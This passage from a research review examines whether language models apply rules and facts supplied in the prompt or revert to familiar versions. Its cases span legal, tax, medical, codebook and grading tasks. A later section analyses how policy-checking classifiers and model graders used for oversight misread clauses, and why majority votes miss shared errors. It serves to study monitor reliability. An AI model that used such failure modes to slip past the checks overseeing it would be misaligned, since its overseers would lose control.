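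Definitions helped less with real contracts. On 1,500 questions, adding the contract's definition raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. The change corrected 163 of the 320 initial errors but made 83 correct answers wrong. Some of the 157 remaining errors may be misreadings, since the definition was in the prompt, but some definitions refer to other parts of the contract that the model didn't see. Some answer keys are also doubtful. When two models checked a sample of 20 contract questions against the sources, both agreed with the key on only 13.

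The invented vocabularies are therefore better evidence about how definitions work, while the contracts show why a missing definition is a practical problem. Many legal tools search a document and give the model only a few passages from it. When Wu and Xiao simulated this, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

### Law that changed before or after the events

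Until the end of 2024, a German tenant needed a signed letter to object to the termination of a lease. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes a question in which a tenant objects by email in February 2025 and the landlord says that the form is invalid. Anyone who applies the old version of section 574b of the German Civil Code will wrongly agree with the landlord.

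The full test has 312 questions about German statutes, which legally trained reviewers selected from 697 drafted by Gemini 3 Pro. They often rejected a question because the amendment didn't change the answer. In 115 of the 312 questions, the law changed after the models' training data ended. The table shows how often two models reached the correct legal outcome on these questions.

| Information supplied | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
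|---|---|---|
| No statute | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| Web search | 47.0% | 63.5% |
| Sections in force on the relevant date, found by similarity search | 83.5% | 87.0% |
| Sections in force on the relevant date, chosen from the table of contents | 83.5% | 83.5% |

The first row measures outdated memory rather than misreading, because those prompts don't include the law. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, and guessing would get about 50% of those right, so the lower scores suggest that the models systematically applied the old rule. Claude also refused to answer 22 questions, but even without those it got only 28 of 93 right.

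When the prompt contained law from the right period, both models usually applied it, but they still reached the wrong outcome 13% to 17% of the time. Reversion to the old law could explain roughly that share at most, and probably explains less, because the search could also have missed the relevant section. Including the statute therefore greatly reduced the errors caused by memory of the repealed rule, which was a serious problem otherwise.

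#### When the older law governs

Courts normally judge an event by the law in force when it happened, so the current version of a law is sometimes the wrong one to apply. In another question from Prior and colleagues, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful then, but an amendment in August 2017 made such orders lawful.

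On 113 questions of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the correct outcome 35.4% of the time without any statutory text and 81.4% of the time with sections chosen from the table of contents for the relevant date. GPT-5.2 improved from 49.6% to 72.6%, but DeepSeek V3.2 improved only from 37.2% to 44.2%. Each model chose its own sections, so DeepSeek may have improved less because it chose badly rather than because it misread the law it received.

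Each question in *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) summarises a Korean judgment and explains a change in the law, so the model doesn't have to find the change itself. The model must then choose, from four combinations of offence and trial dates, the only one that would lead to the same judgment. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Correct when the old rule governs | Correct when the new rule governs |
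|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 5.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | Low | 42.7% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Minimal | 20.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not adjustable | 0.0% | 62.0% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 did far worse than chance when the old rule governed, so it was favouring dates under the new rule rather than guessing. This need not come from memory, because a description of a new rule could itself prompt a model to apply it. A little more reasoning helped both models substantially, unlike in several of the altered-puzzle experiments. However, the 100 questions come from only 54 judgments, and eight of the questions concern amended statutes. The rest concern constitutional rulings and changes in precedent.

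Direct evidence on amended statutes is scarce. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, LawShift, in which models failed to reflect new provisions and reverted to outdated legal concepts. Most legal benchmarks could not detect this error. *NitiBench+* (2026) examined 53 and found that 44 cite statutes in their reference answers, but only 9 record which version applies and none grades a model on it.

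### Tax rules with different numbers

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can calculate with changed numbers, not just reproduce them. They changed numbers in the rules, the cases or both in SARA, a public set of US tax provisions and short cases. The prompt contained the full rules. A program written in Prolog, a language for logical rules, calculated the new correct answers.

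They also estimated how familiar each model was with the original test by asking it to pick out an original test item from among several close paraphrases. The familiarity score is adjusted for chance and for a preference for certain answer positions, so 0% means no better than chance and 100% means perfect recognition. The table gives the lowest estimate for each model alongside its accuracy. The yes/no questions ask whether a statement about a case is true, and the other questions ask for the exact amount of tax.

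| Model | Familiarity with SARA | Yes/no: original | Yes/no: new rules | Yes/no: new rules and cases | Exact tax: original | Exact tax: new rules | Exact tax: new rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5% | 99% | 84% | 75% | 81% | 75% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 96% | 83% | 70% | 73% | 68% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.2% | 95% | 84% | 85% | 49% | 30% | 34% |
| o4-mini | 56.6% | 97% | 85% | 79% | 59% | 65% | 43% |
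| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 80% | 81% | 84% | 42% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 80% | 81% | 80% | 10% | 20% | 15% |

The yes/no results suggest that memory inflated the original scores. The four models most familiar with SARA lost 11 to 15 points when the rules changed, and the other two lost nothing. Kordjamshidi and colleagues caution that this association doesn't establish a cause. The two less familiar models are also older and started from much lower scores.

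The results for exact amounts are different. A remembered amount would be wrong once a rule change altered the tax, so a model usually needs the new numbers to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 81% to 75%, and three of the six models did better with the new rules. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 30%, but the other models seem to have used the new rules in the prompt about as well as the original ones.

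Harder arithmetic may explain part of the fall in accuracy on yes/no questions. When the researchers also changed the cases, they made each false statement differ from the correct tax by only about 1% to 5%, so a rough calculation was no longer enough. They report accuracy but not whether the wrong answers matched the original answers, so the results don't give an override rate.

In a second version of the test, the models only translated each case into logical facts, and the Prolog program applied the rules. GPT-5.2 scored 94% on the yes/no questions with new rules, compared with 96% on the originals. It could evidently extract the facts of a case, so its losses in the direct test probably came from applying the rules. But the program already contained the changed rules, so this version doesn't test whether the model would have read the new numbers correctly.

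### Misleading law and invented citations

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, found that false information in the prompt does a great deal of damage even when a model knows the law, which suggests that memory does not dominate legal answers. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered first from memory, then with the text of both laws, and finally with versions altered to imply a wrong answer by changing dates, exceptions or the relationship between provisions.

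Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory and 97.5% with the real text, but only 14.0% with the altered text. GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, scored 62.6%, 92.5% and 13.4% in the same three conditions. The prompt allowed the models to disregard context that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy, although the models were following a document rather than a user's opinion. They count it as a failure because a lawyer who receives a corrupted text needs to know that it is wrong. Many of the same answers may be right if judged by faithfulness to the text. The real-world answer is also the answer under the memorised version, so an override rate on these items could be no higher than 14.0% for Gemini.

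The 70.5% may overstate how much European law Gemini had memorised. In a separate test with legal exam questions, it chose the correct option about 65% of the time when it saw only the answer options. A correct answer without the source text can therefore come from clues in the options. If the model did not firmly remember how two obscure regulations interact, it had little memory that could override the altered text.

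Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tested whether models relied on memorized court judgments. Each of 5,314 questions shows a passage from a legal opinion that cites another case and asks which of five statements describes what that case decided. GPT-4o-mini produced a second version of the questions, replacing the case names and citations with invented ones but keeping the legal reasoning. GPT-4o's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

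This is good evidence that GPT-4o didn't rely mainly on famous case names, but weaker evidence against reliance on memory in general, because about 90% of each passage was unchanged and could still have been familiar. The correct answer also stayed the same, so the experiment can't show whether the model would substitute an expected answer for the one the text supports.

### Medication warnings that no longer apply

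Many drug warnings apply only to certain patients. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models withdraw a warning when the patient no longer meets its condition. Their benchmark, MedPIC-Bench, has 284 standard questions and 183 in which a changed patient fact determines whether a rule applies.

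Under one rule, older adults need a lower dose of immediate-release tramadol, an opioid painkiller, if their creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) is below 30 mL per minute. The right-hand column shows a benchmark question, and the left-hand column illustrates a matching case with an invented clearance of 25.

| | Warning applies | Warning does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Man of 73 with back pain, clearance 25 | Man of 73 with back pain, clearance 52 |
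| Question | Which painkiller needs a lower dose because of his kidney function? | The same |
| Options | Acetaminophen, codeine, hydrocodone, tramadol, none of the above | The same |
| Correct answer | Tramadol | None of the above |

Lingshu-32B, a medical model, received the question about the man with a clearance of 52. It repeated the figure and wrote that "None of the above" was correct. It then added that patients with moderately reduced kidney function should take less tramadol, and chose tramadol as its final answer.

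The 28 models averaged 63.6% on the standard questions and 45.1% on the changed ones, and every model did worse on the changed ones. On the changed questions, they were right 57.7% of the time when the new fact made a warning apply and 37.1% when it removed one. On average, they answered both questions in a pair correctly 20.0% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 48.3% of the time.

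Hou and colleagues also examined the wrong answers to questions in which the warning no longer applied. The model mentioned the changed fact in 85.6% of these answers and kept the same choice of drug in 69.8%. Since the models got 62.9% of the questions wrong, they kept the old choice on roughly 44% of all the questions (0.629 × 0.698). A model can repeat a patient's details without using them, so mentioning the changed fact may be weak evidence that the model used it.

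The prompt gave the patient's facts but not the rule. A model that had learned a different threshold for tramadol could read the clearance of 52 correctly and still give the wrong answer, so the 44% is only loosely comparable with an override rate. Lingshu's answer is a clearer failure than most because the model had already written the correct conclusion.

#### Whether the changed questions are simply harder

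The fall from 63.6% to 45.1% can't settle this, because the two figures come from different sets of questions. Changed questions also vary widely in difficulty. Average accuracy was 84.5% when the changed fact was pregnancy but 30.0% when it was another medical condition that triggers a rule.

The 20.0% for complete pairs follows from low accuracy in general and doesn't by itself show that the models ignored the change. A model that answered each of two unrelated questions correctly 45.1% of the time would get both right about 20% of the time (0.451 × 0.451).

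A fairer comparison uses 67 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same drugs and question, but the warning applies in only one. In each group of models, it was more than twice as common to be right only when the warning applied as to be right only when it didn't. The difficulty of the medical topic can't explain this difference, because the topic is the same in both cases.

The answer options might explain why models are less accurate at withdrawing warnings than at applying them. When a warning stops applying, the correct answer can change from the name of a drug to "None of the above", and models may avoid that option for reasons unrelated to medicine. Molfetta and colleagues replaced the correct option in ordinary medical exam questions with a statement that none of the options was correct. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 62.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 90.1% to 70.7% for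 GPT-OSS 120B, although no patient fact had changed. In MedPIC-Bench, GPT-OSS 120B was only 6 points less accurate at withdrawing warnings than at applying them, so a tendency to avoid "None of the above" could account for the whole gap.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced answer options to test whether high scores on medical exams reflect logical reasoning or pattern recognition. A lower score after the replacement is hard to interpret, because the model may have relied on a familiar answer or may be bad at recognising that the right answer is missing.

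General caution is another possible cause. Post-training may teach a model to warn when in doubt, which would make it less likely to withdraw a warning even if it had no strong memory of the particular drug. In the closest available comparison, medical training left the asymmetry about the same. MedGemma-27B was right 76.1% of the time when a warning applied and 32.4% when it didn't, while the general model Gemma-3-27B scored 53.5% and 10.3%. Each model's accuracy was about 43 points lower when the warning didn't apply.

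The asymmetry didn't appear in three of the 28 models, which withdrew warnings at least as reliably as they applied them. One was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model in the study, which scored 77.9% when the warning didn't apply and 74.6% when it did.

### Diagnoses that should change with the symptoms

In psychology, the Einstellung effect is the tendency to keep using a familiar solution when a problem needs a different one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, published in 2025, examined this kind of rigidity in medical questions. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a public diagnosis dataset to build a much larger test, with 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions. To make each pair, they replaced the symptoms that pointed to one disease with symptoms that pointed to a rival and left the rest of the description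 unchanged.

Their main measure is the share of pairs, among those where the model diagnosed the original patient correctly, in which it gives the altered patient the same diagnosis. It is therefore an override rate for cases the model had shown it could solve. Readers can also use the published figures to calculate how often the model switched to the correct rival diagnosis and how often it chose a third disease.

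| Model | Original patient diagnosed correctly | Altered patient: kept the old diagnosis | Altered patient: correct new diagnosis | Altered patient: another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29.4% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 27.1% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.0% | 66.1% | 15.9% | 18.0% |

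These models kept the old diagnosis far more often than they switched to the right one. In over 35% of its errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive new symptom. In the rest, it mentioned the symptom but analysed it too little or explained it away.

The models were better at recognising the correct diagnosis than at reaching it themselves. Chen and colleagues accepted a pair only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed that the altered description pointed to the rival disease. At least one of GPT-5 and Gemini must therefore have approved each altered case, yet both usually failed to reach the approved diagnosis when tested.

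Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to strong statistical expectations, but their choice of cases complicates this explanation. They kept only cases in which the dataset gave the true disease and its closest rival almost equal probability, with a difference of less than 0.5%. The true disease therefore had hardly any advantage before the symptoms changed, at least in the dataset. A model could also keep the original diagnosis because most of the description was unchanged and still fitted it.

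Four physicians judged 96.1% of a sample of 1,500 pairs to be valid, so faulty items can't explain most of the errors. But they were reviewing the pairs for quality. The paper gives no accuracy for physicians diagnosing the altered patients, so it is unclear how difficult the cases are for a careful human reader.

The results for the three sizes of Qwen3 contradict the paper's further conclusion that larger models are more prone to the effect. The model with 14 billion parameters kept the old diagnosis 54.2% of the time, compared with 43.5% at 32 billion and 43.3% at 235 billion.

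### What separates the legal results from the medical ones

The legal studies contain more examples of models following the text, while the medical studies contain more of models keeping a familiar answer. The tests also differ in whether the prompt includes the rule, so this may not be a difference between law and medicine.

| Study | Where the rule comes from | What the researchers change | What a wrong answer may reflect |
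|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Xiao, definition withheld | Missing from the prompt | The meaning of a word | The ordinary meaning |
| Prior and colleagues, no statute | The model's memory | Which version of the law governs | Memory of the wrong version |
| Kordjamshidi and colleagues | The prompt | Numbers in rules and cases | Memory or poor calculation |
| Molfetta and colleagues, altered laws | The prompt | The content of the laws | Reliance on the altered text |
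| Arvin | The passage and the answer options | Names and citations | A wrong choice, with no rival answer from memory to detect |
| Hou and colleagues | The model's memory | A fact about the patient | A familiar warning, caution or avoidance of "none" |
| Chen and colleagues | The model's memory | The decisive symptoms | Attachment to the first diagnosis, or other symptoms that still fit it |

In law, models did badly when they had to recall the rule and much better when the prompt contained it. The two medical tests that changed patient facts always required models to recall the rule. When the prompt contained medical evidence, as in the altered trial reports about bowling balls and mustard gas, models followed it. Whether the prompt contains the rule may matter more than whether the task is legal or medical. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is an exception, since it often disregarded definitions in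 the prompt.

Neither medical test gives the model a guideline with a changed threshold. If the prompt raised the tramadol limit from 30 to 60, the man with a clearance of 52 would need a lower dose, and a model that applied the original rule would wrongly answer that he didn't. This would test whether the model follows the altered text, but it would also reverse the usual direction of the error, so a cautious model would be more likely to answer correctly.

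Only Molfetta and colleagues tested law and medicine with the same method. They conclude that law is the more fragile field, and for six of their seven models, accuracy fell more in law than in medicine when misleading text replaced reliable text. But with misleading text, four of the seven models scored lower in medicine than in law. Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.8% in law and 11.9% in medicine, whereas GPT-OSS 120B scored 13.4% in law and 54.8% in medicine.

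The supplied text also mattered more for the legal questions than for the medical ones. The legal questions depended on how two particular laws interact, so the real text raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 27 points. The medical exam questions already described the patient, and a reliable background passage added less than 3 points. A misleading law therefore replaced information the model needed, but a model given a misleading medical passage still had the patient description in the question.

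## Models that read rules, specifications and oversight policies

An organisation that handles more messages, payments or answers than its staff can check may use a language model to check them against a policy written in ordinary language. The model receives the policy and a case and returns a verdict, and a program acts on the verdict by blocking a message, flagging a payment, recording a grade or permitting an AI agent to take its next step. If the model substitutes an expected rule for the written one, the organisation enforces the substituted rule, and staff can't detect this by reading the policy.

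*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes one such chain, which checks programmers' prompts to coding assistants for material that should not leave the company. Its main classifier is gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that reads the rules from a plain-language policy file. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with a built-in policy covering more than 80 types of risk. At run time, an operator can use only part of that policy, narrow or broaden it, or replace it with new rules.

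### Where a misreading can enter

Suppose a housing association uses a model to check its outgoing messages and payments. Its policy has four clauses:

1. In this policy, "personal data" means bank details and medical records only.
2. Block any message that contains personal data, unless the recipient is the person it concerns.
3. Hold any payment above €200 for a second signature.
4. The checker must not block a message to the housing ombudsman, whatever it contains.

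Each clause departs from what a model might expect of such a policy.

| Source of the error | Case | Verdict under the policy | Likely verdict from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined term | A message gives a plumber a tenant's name and phone number | Allow | Block, because "personal data" usually includes both |
| Exception | A message gives a tenant her own bank details | Allow | Block |
| Changed threshold | A payment of €350 | Hold | Allow, if the model expects a limit of €1,000 |
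| "Must not" | A complaint to the ombudsman includes a medical record | Allow | Block |

Three of these errors make the checker too strict, and people will probably complain when their messages don't arrive. The error about payments makes it too lenient, and since the money goes out as usual, nobody has a reason to look at the verdict.

### Classifiers that receive a policy with each case

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers have usually trained and tested such classifiers under one fixed policy. A high score on such a test doesn't show that a model reads the policy, because a model that had only learned the usual categories would score just as well. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen receives a custom policy as context but keeps its own fixed set of safety categories, so editing the policy for such a model may have little effect.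 *PolicyGuard* compares four models and several policy formats, but these comparisons don't vary the policy's content, so they can't show whether gpt-oss-safeguard would follow a changed clause.

A better test varies the policy and keeps the case the same. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this with images, scoring whether a model changes its decision when a different policy reverses the correct answer. In a similar test with text, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took cases that violated a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe". In a separate test, they rearranged the rules, which should not affect any verdict.

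| Model | Verdict changed to "safe" after the rule was gone | Same verdict after reordering | Accuracy in original order | Accuracy after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 79.6% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 89.1% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard, a model built specifically to apply custom policies, had the highest accuracy on the original lists but did worst when the violated rule was missing. Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that its specialised training weakened its ability to reason about policies. Their comparison can't establish this, because DynaGuard-8B is twice the size of the Qwen model and they didn't test DynaGuard before that training.

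They also suggest that the classifiers judge the content by prior expectations instead of the rules. But with the whole policy deleted, all three models almost always answered "safe". This counts against the suggestion, because the content alone rarely triggered an "unsafe" verdict. A remaining rule may have triggered it instead, if the model stretched that rule to cover the case. The model would still be misreading the policy, but not necessarily because it remembered another one. It is unclear whether the 64% for Qwen3-4B includes cases it had judged safe from the start. If it does, the model's score is higher partly because it missed violations.

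Reasoning helped in both tests, but less in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), where classifiers that reasoned before answering beat the others by 3% to 4% on custom policies.

### Codebooks that redefine familiar categories

Political scientists use a similar arrangement to turn news reports into data. Their policy is a codebook, which defines the categories for sorting texts. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) shows that two codebooks can define the same word differently. A US crowd-counting project includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while another scheme excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its "protest" category. A model that relied on the everyday meaning of "protest" would apply both codebooks the same way.

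Halterman and Keith tested small open models in three ways. They replaced the category names with neutral labels, swapped the names between definitions, and added an exception saying that a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant. To pass the last test, a model had to drop the category when the codebook contained the exception and the document discussed an elephant, and keep it otherwise. The models did poorly on this test, and did worse with neutral or swapped names than with the original ones. In one case, Mistral-7B put a sentence about education funding in a welfare category whose definition explicitly excludes education.

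In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) turned the swap into a full altered-text test. They attached every definition to a different category name and recorded whether each answer followed the new definition or kept the original label. The share that kept the original label is an override rate, but here the model replaces the text with the familiar meaning of a name rather than a memorised passage.

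| Model | Texts | Followed the supplied definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Party programmes | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | US protests | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Political violence in Pakistan | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% |
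| Llama-3.3-70B | Party programmes | 0.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

The Llama results are less certain because they come from 200 documents and a single rearrangement per dataset. Many answers matched neither version, especially with 49 categories, which suggests that the swap also confused the models.

Fine-tuning on texts labelled under the original codebook made the models give the original label more often in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 5 to 29 percentage points. They followed the new definitions reliably more often in only one combination, by 2 points. Their accuracy under the original codebook also improved, so an organisation that monitored only that accuracy would see progress while its classifier became harder to switch to new definitions.

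Worked examples in the prompt had a much larger effect than definitions. With new definitions but old examples, Mistral-7B's F1-score under the new scheme was about 0.02. When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. An organisation that rewrites a clause but leaves the old examples in the prompt may therefore keep enforcing the previous policy.

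#### How realistic the swaps are

Models respond better to a changed definition when it makes a category broader or narrower, as real revisions usually do, than when a codebook gives "assassination" the definition of a riot, which looks like a misprint. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked models to find toxic messages using definitions borrowed from other datasets. The models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points fewer messages than human annotators did under narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group such as a race or religion, and 9 to 13 points more under the broadest definitions.

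The models still kept many of their first judgments. Adding definitions, examples or both removed 34.8% of the errors they made when given only the name of the task, and 20.8% of those made with over 90% confidence. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human labels, since people differ about what is toxic, and no definition would remove those. The models' stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, so users couldn't tell from it that a definition was wrong for the dataset.

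*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that depend on fine distinctions. Under its codebook, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, holding one as a protest and ending one as yielding. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average F1-score of four small models from 0.46 to 0.63. Reversing the order of the entries then changed 21% of the answers but hardly changed overall accuracy, because it corrected about as many answers as it spoiled.

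The models scored 0.52 using this detailed codebook with neutral category names, so they could apply many of the definitions. They scored 0.08 when the names were swapped. Familiar names seem to explain the difference, but the swapped prompts still contained some of the original names in their instructions and examples, so the models may have been following one part of a contradictory prompt.

These codebook studies used open models, many with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Stronger models may do much better, since GPT-6-astra followed nearly all of the redefined words in the earlier test of local definitions. The codebook results are therefore good evidence that a model can be accurate without reading the definitions, but they give a poor estimate of how often the best current models fail to read them.

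### Instructions and specifications that go against habit

A policy can also govern how a model writes. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,012 questions in English and Chinese, with instructions that go against what models learn in post-training. In one, the model must give ten pieces of advice without using a list or separate paragraphs. In another, it must answer ten simple questions with exactly five mistakes. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in English, GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 34.4%. Reasoning helped here too, as Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% in its reasoning version and 40.3% in its non-reasoning version.

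The overall score combines two abilities that can conflict. On most questions, a model gets credit for following an odd request. But on one group, it gets credit for objecting, for example when a sum comes to 1,520 and the answer options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 5.9% on that group in English, compared with 34.8% for the other version, even though the reasoning version scored higher overall.

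A model can break one of these instructions without misreading it. It may identify "no bullet points" correctly and still produce bullet points out of habit, much as models detected a "not" without changing their answer. The user gets the wrong format either way, but the cause affects which remedy is likely to work.

The largest group of questions asks for code without comments, and most models scored between 60% and 86% on it in English. Comments don't affect what a program does, so these scores are little evidence of whether a model would implement an unusual specification. For example, a specification for a billing program might require amounts of exactly half a cent to be rounded down. Programmers usually round them up, and code that does so would look correct and give the right result for almost every bill.

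A program can check for this kind of error precisely if someone derives the test from the specification. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, it may build the usual rounding rule into both instead of the specified one, and every test will pass. So far, the argument that models will fall back on a familiar specification rests on evidence from related tasks, and that evidence is mixed. Models reused old solutions on altered puzzles, but most calculated exact tax amounts about as well with changed rules as with the original ones.

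### Graders that disagree with the reference answer

Developers often use one model to grade another. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and the answer to be marked, and should judge only whether the two answers agree, regardless of what it learned about the subject in training. If the reference answer in a quiz about a novel gives Lyon as the capital of France, the grader should mark "Lyon" as correct and "Paris" as wrong.

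*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that graders fail to grade by the reference answer when it is swapped for one that contradicts their knowledge. As a control, the study took cases where the grader's own answer differed from the original reference and made the grader's answer the reference. The grader was then almost exactly as accurate as with the original. The failures therefore come from the conflict with the grader's knowledge, not from the swap itself, the instructions or the output format.

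This comes closest to showing prior-driven misreading of all the evidence on models that apply a supplied standard. It also matters beyond novels and quizzes. For example, if a reference answer describes a law that changed after the grader's training, the grader will mark up-to-date answers as wrong. Developers who use those grades to train another model will pass on the outdated law.

None of these studies changes one clause in an organisation's working policy and counts how often a current model returns the verdict that the usual clause would give. The evidence for expecting such errors in oversight therefore comes partly from law and medicine. In the tests on German statutes, supplying the rule prevented many errors but not all. A policy checker always has the rule in its prompt, so the medical tests that left the rule out are weaker evidence.

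### Ambiguous rules are a different problem

The housing policy determines whether to hold a payment of €350. A rule that messages must be "respectful" leaves much more to judgment, so readers can reach different verdicts without misreading it.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how often models disagree about whether a response complies with a rule. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. One of the most disputed rules required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and it is hard to see what wording would settle whether a response does this.

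They measure disagreement as entropy:

disagreement = −Σ P(*y*) log P(*y*)

Here P(*y*) is the share of readers who give verdict *y*. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy of five readers' verdicts is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

Two methods modelled on legal practice made the models' verdicts significantly more consistent. The first left the rule unchanged and told all five models how to interpret it, for example narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. For the five most disputed rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no such guidance. Without guidance, all five tended to read rules broadly, although this varied by rule. The second method rewrote the rule. One model read it under 12 different interpretive instructions, and another step revised the wording until those readings agreed more often.

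Consistency between models is a good aim when a rule is vague, but it doesn't show that they have read the rule correctly. If five models all block the plumber's message because phone numbers are usually personal data, the entropy of their answers is zero and they are all wrong. Rewriting a rule to maximise agreement could make matters worse by moving an unusual clause towards the version that models already tend to substitute for it. Someone who knows the policy's purpose has to check that the revision preserves it.

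#### Words that a policy leaves undefined

If a policy doesn't define a term, its readers fall back on the ordinary meaning. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether models give stable answers about ordinary meaning, since some American judges have begun to consult them on it. They gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios, such as one asking whether a navigation system is a car "accessory", each in nine wordings. For instance, a wording might reverse the order of the options or ask whether the model disagreed that the person was covered.

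In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both answers at least once across the nine wordings. Some models were more consistent than that figure suggests. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Much of the inconsistency came from wordings that asked about disagreement or added a "not" to a statement, which can also confuse people. Seven of the 15 models had no instruction training, and none of the 15 is among today's leading models.

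About 30 people judged each scenario, and GPT-4's answers to the simplest wording predicted the majority view at best 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one scenario, a policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", and a sculptor's bathtub cracks and leaks paint. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people did. This may be closer to a misreading than a dispute about meaning, because the policy requires water and the tub held paint. But the question asked specifically about "internal source", which a bathtub plausibly is, so GPT-4 may have considered only whether the tub fit that term.

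### Why a second and third reader may not help

Suppose a model misreads its policy in 2% of cases. No study described here measures this rate for a working policy. In 10,000 decisions, the model would misread the policy 200 times, probably not evenly across cases. If 500 of the decisions depend on an unusual clause and all 200 errors fall among them, the model is wrong in 40% of the cases for which the organisation wrote that clause.

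An obvious precaution is to have three readers and take the majority verdict. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them misread the same case:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

That leaves about 12 misreadings in 10,000. But three copies of one model have the same prior, so a clause that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. The table shows how quickly shared errors remove the benefit if each reader still has a 2% error rate and errors not shared by all three are independent.

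| Share of each reader's errors that all three have in common | Misreadings left after a majority vote |
|---|---|
| None | about 12 |
| One tenth | about 30 |
| Half | about 103 |
| All | 200 |

Sending disagreements to a person has the same weakness. If the three readers' errors were independent, they would disagree in about 588 cases, and a person who reviewed those would see practically every misreading. If the readers all made the same errors, they would never disagree, and the person would see none of the misreadings.

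In the earlier test with missing definitions, a majority vote among ten answers from one model failed to correct 62% of its initial errors. The share for policies is unknown, but if it were the same, 124 of the 200 misreadings would remain. Using models from different developers should help, but the improvement may be limited because the models learn from similar text and made many of the same mistakes in that test.

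Models can also make the same error because the policy itself is defective. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examined documents that different models mislabelled and treated the shared errors as a sign of faults in the codebook or the reference labels. In one codebook, the defect was visible in the text. A shared prior could also cause such errors, so someone has to read the clause. If the clause is clear and the models still agree on the wrong verdict, a faulty policy does not explain the error.

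### When a reader should tolerate drafting slips

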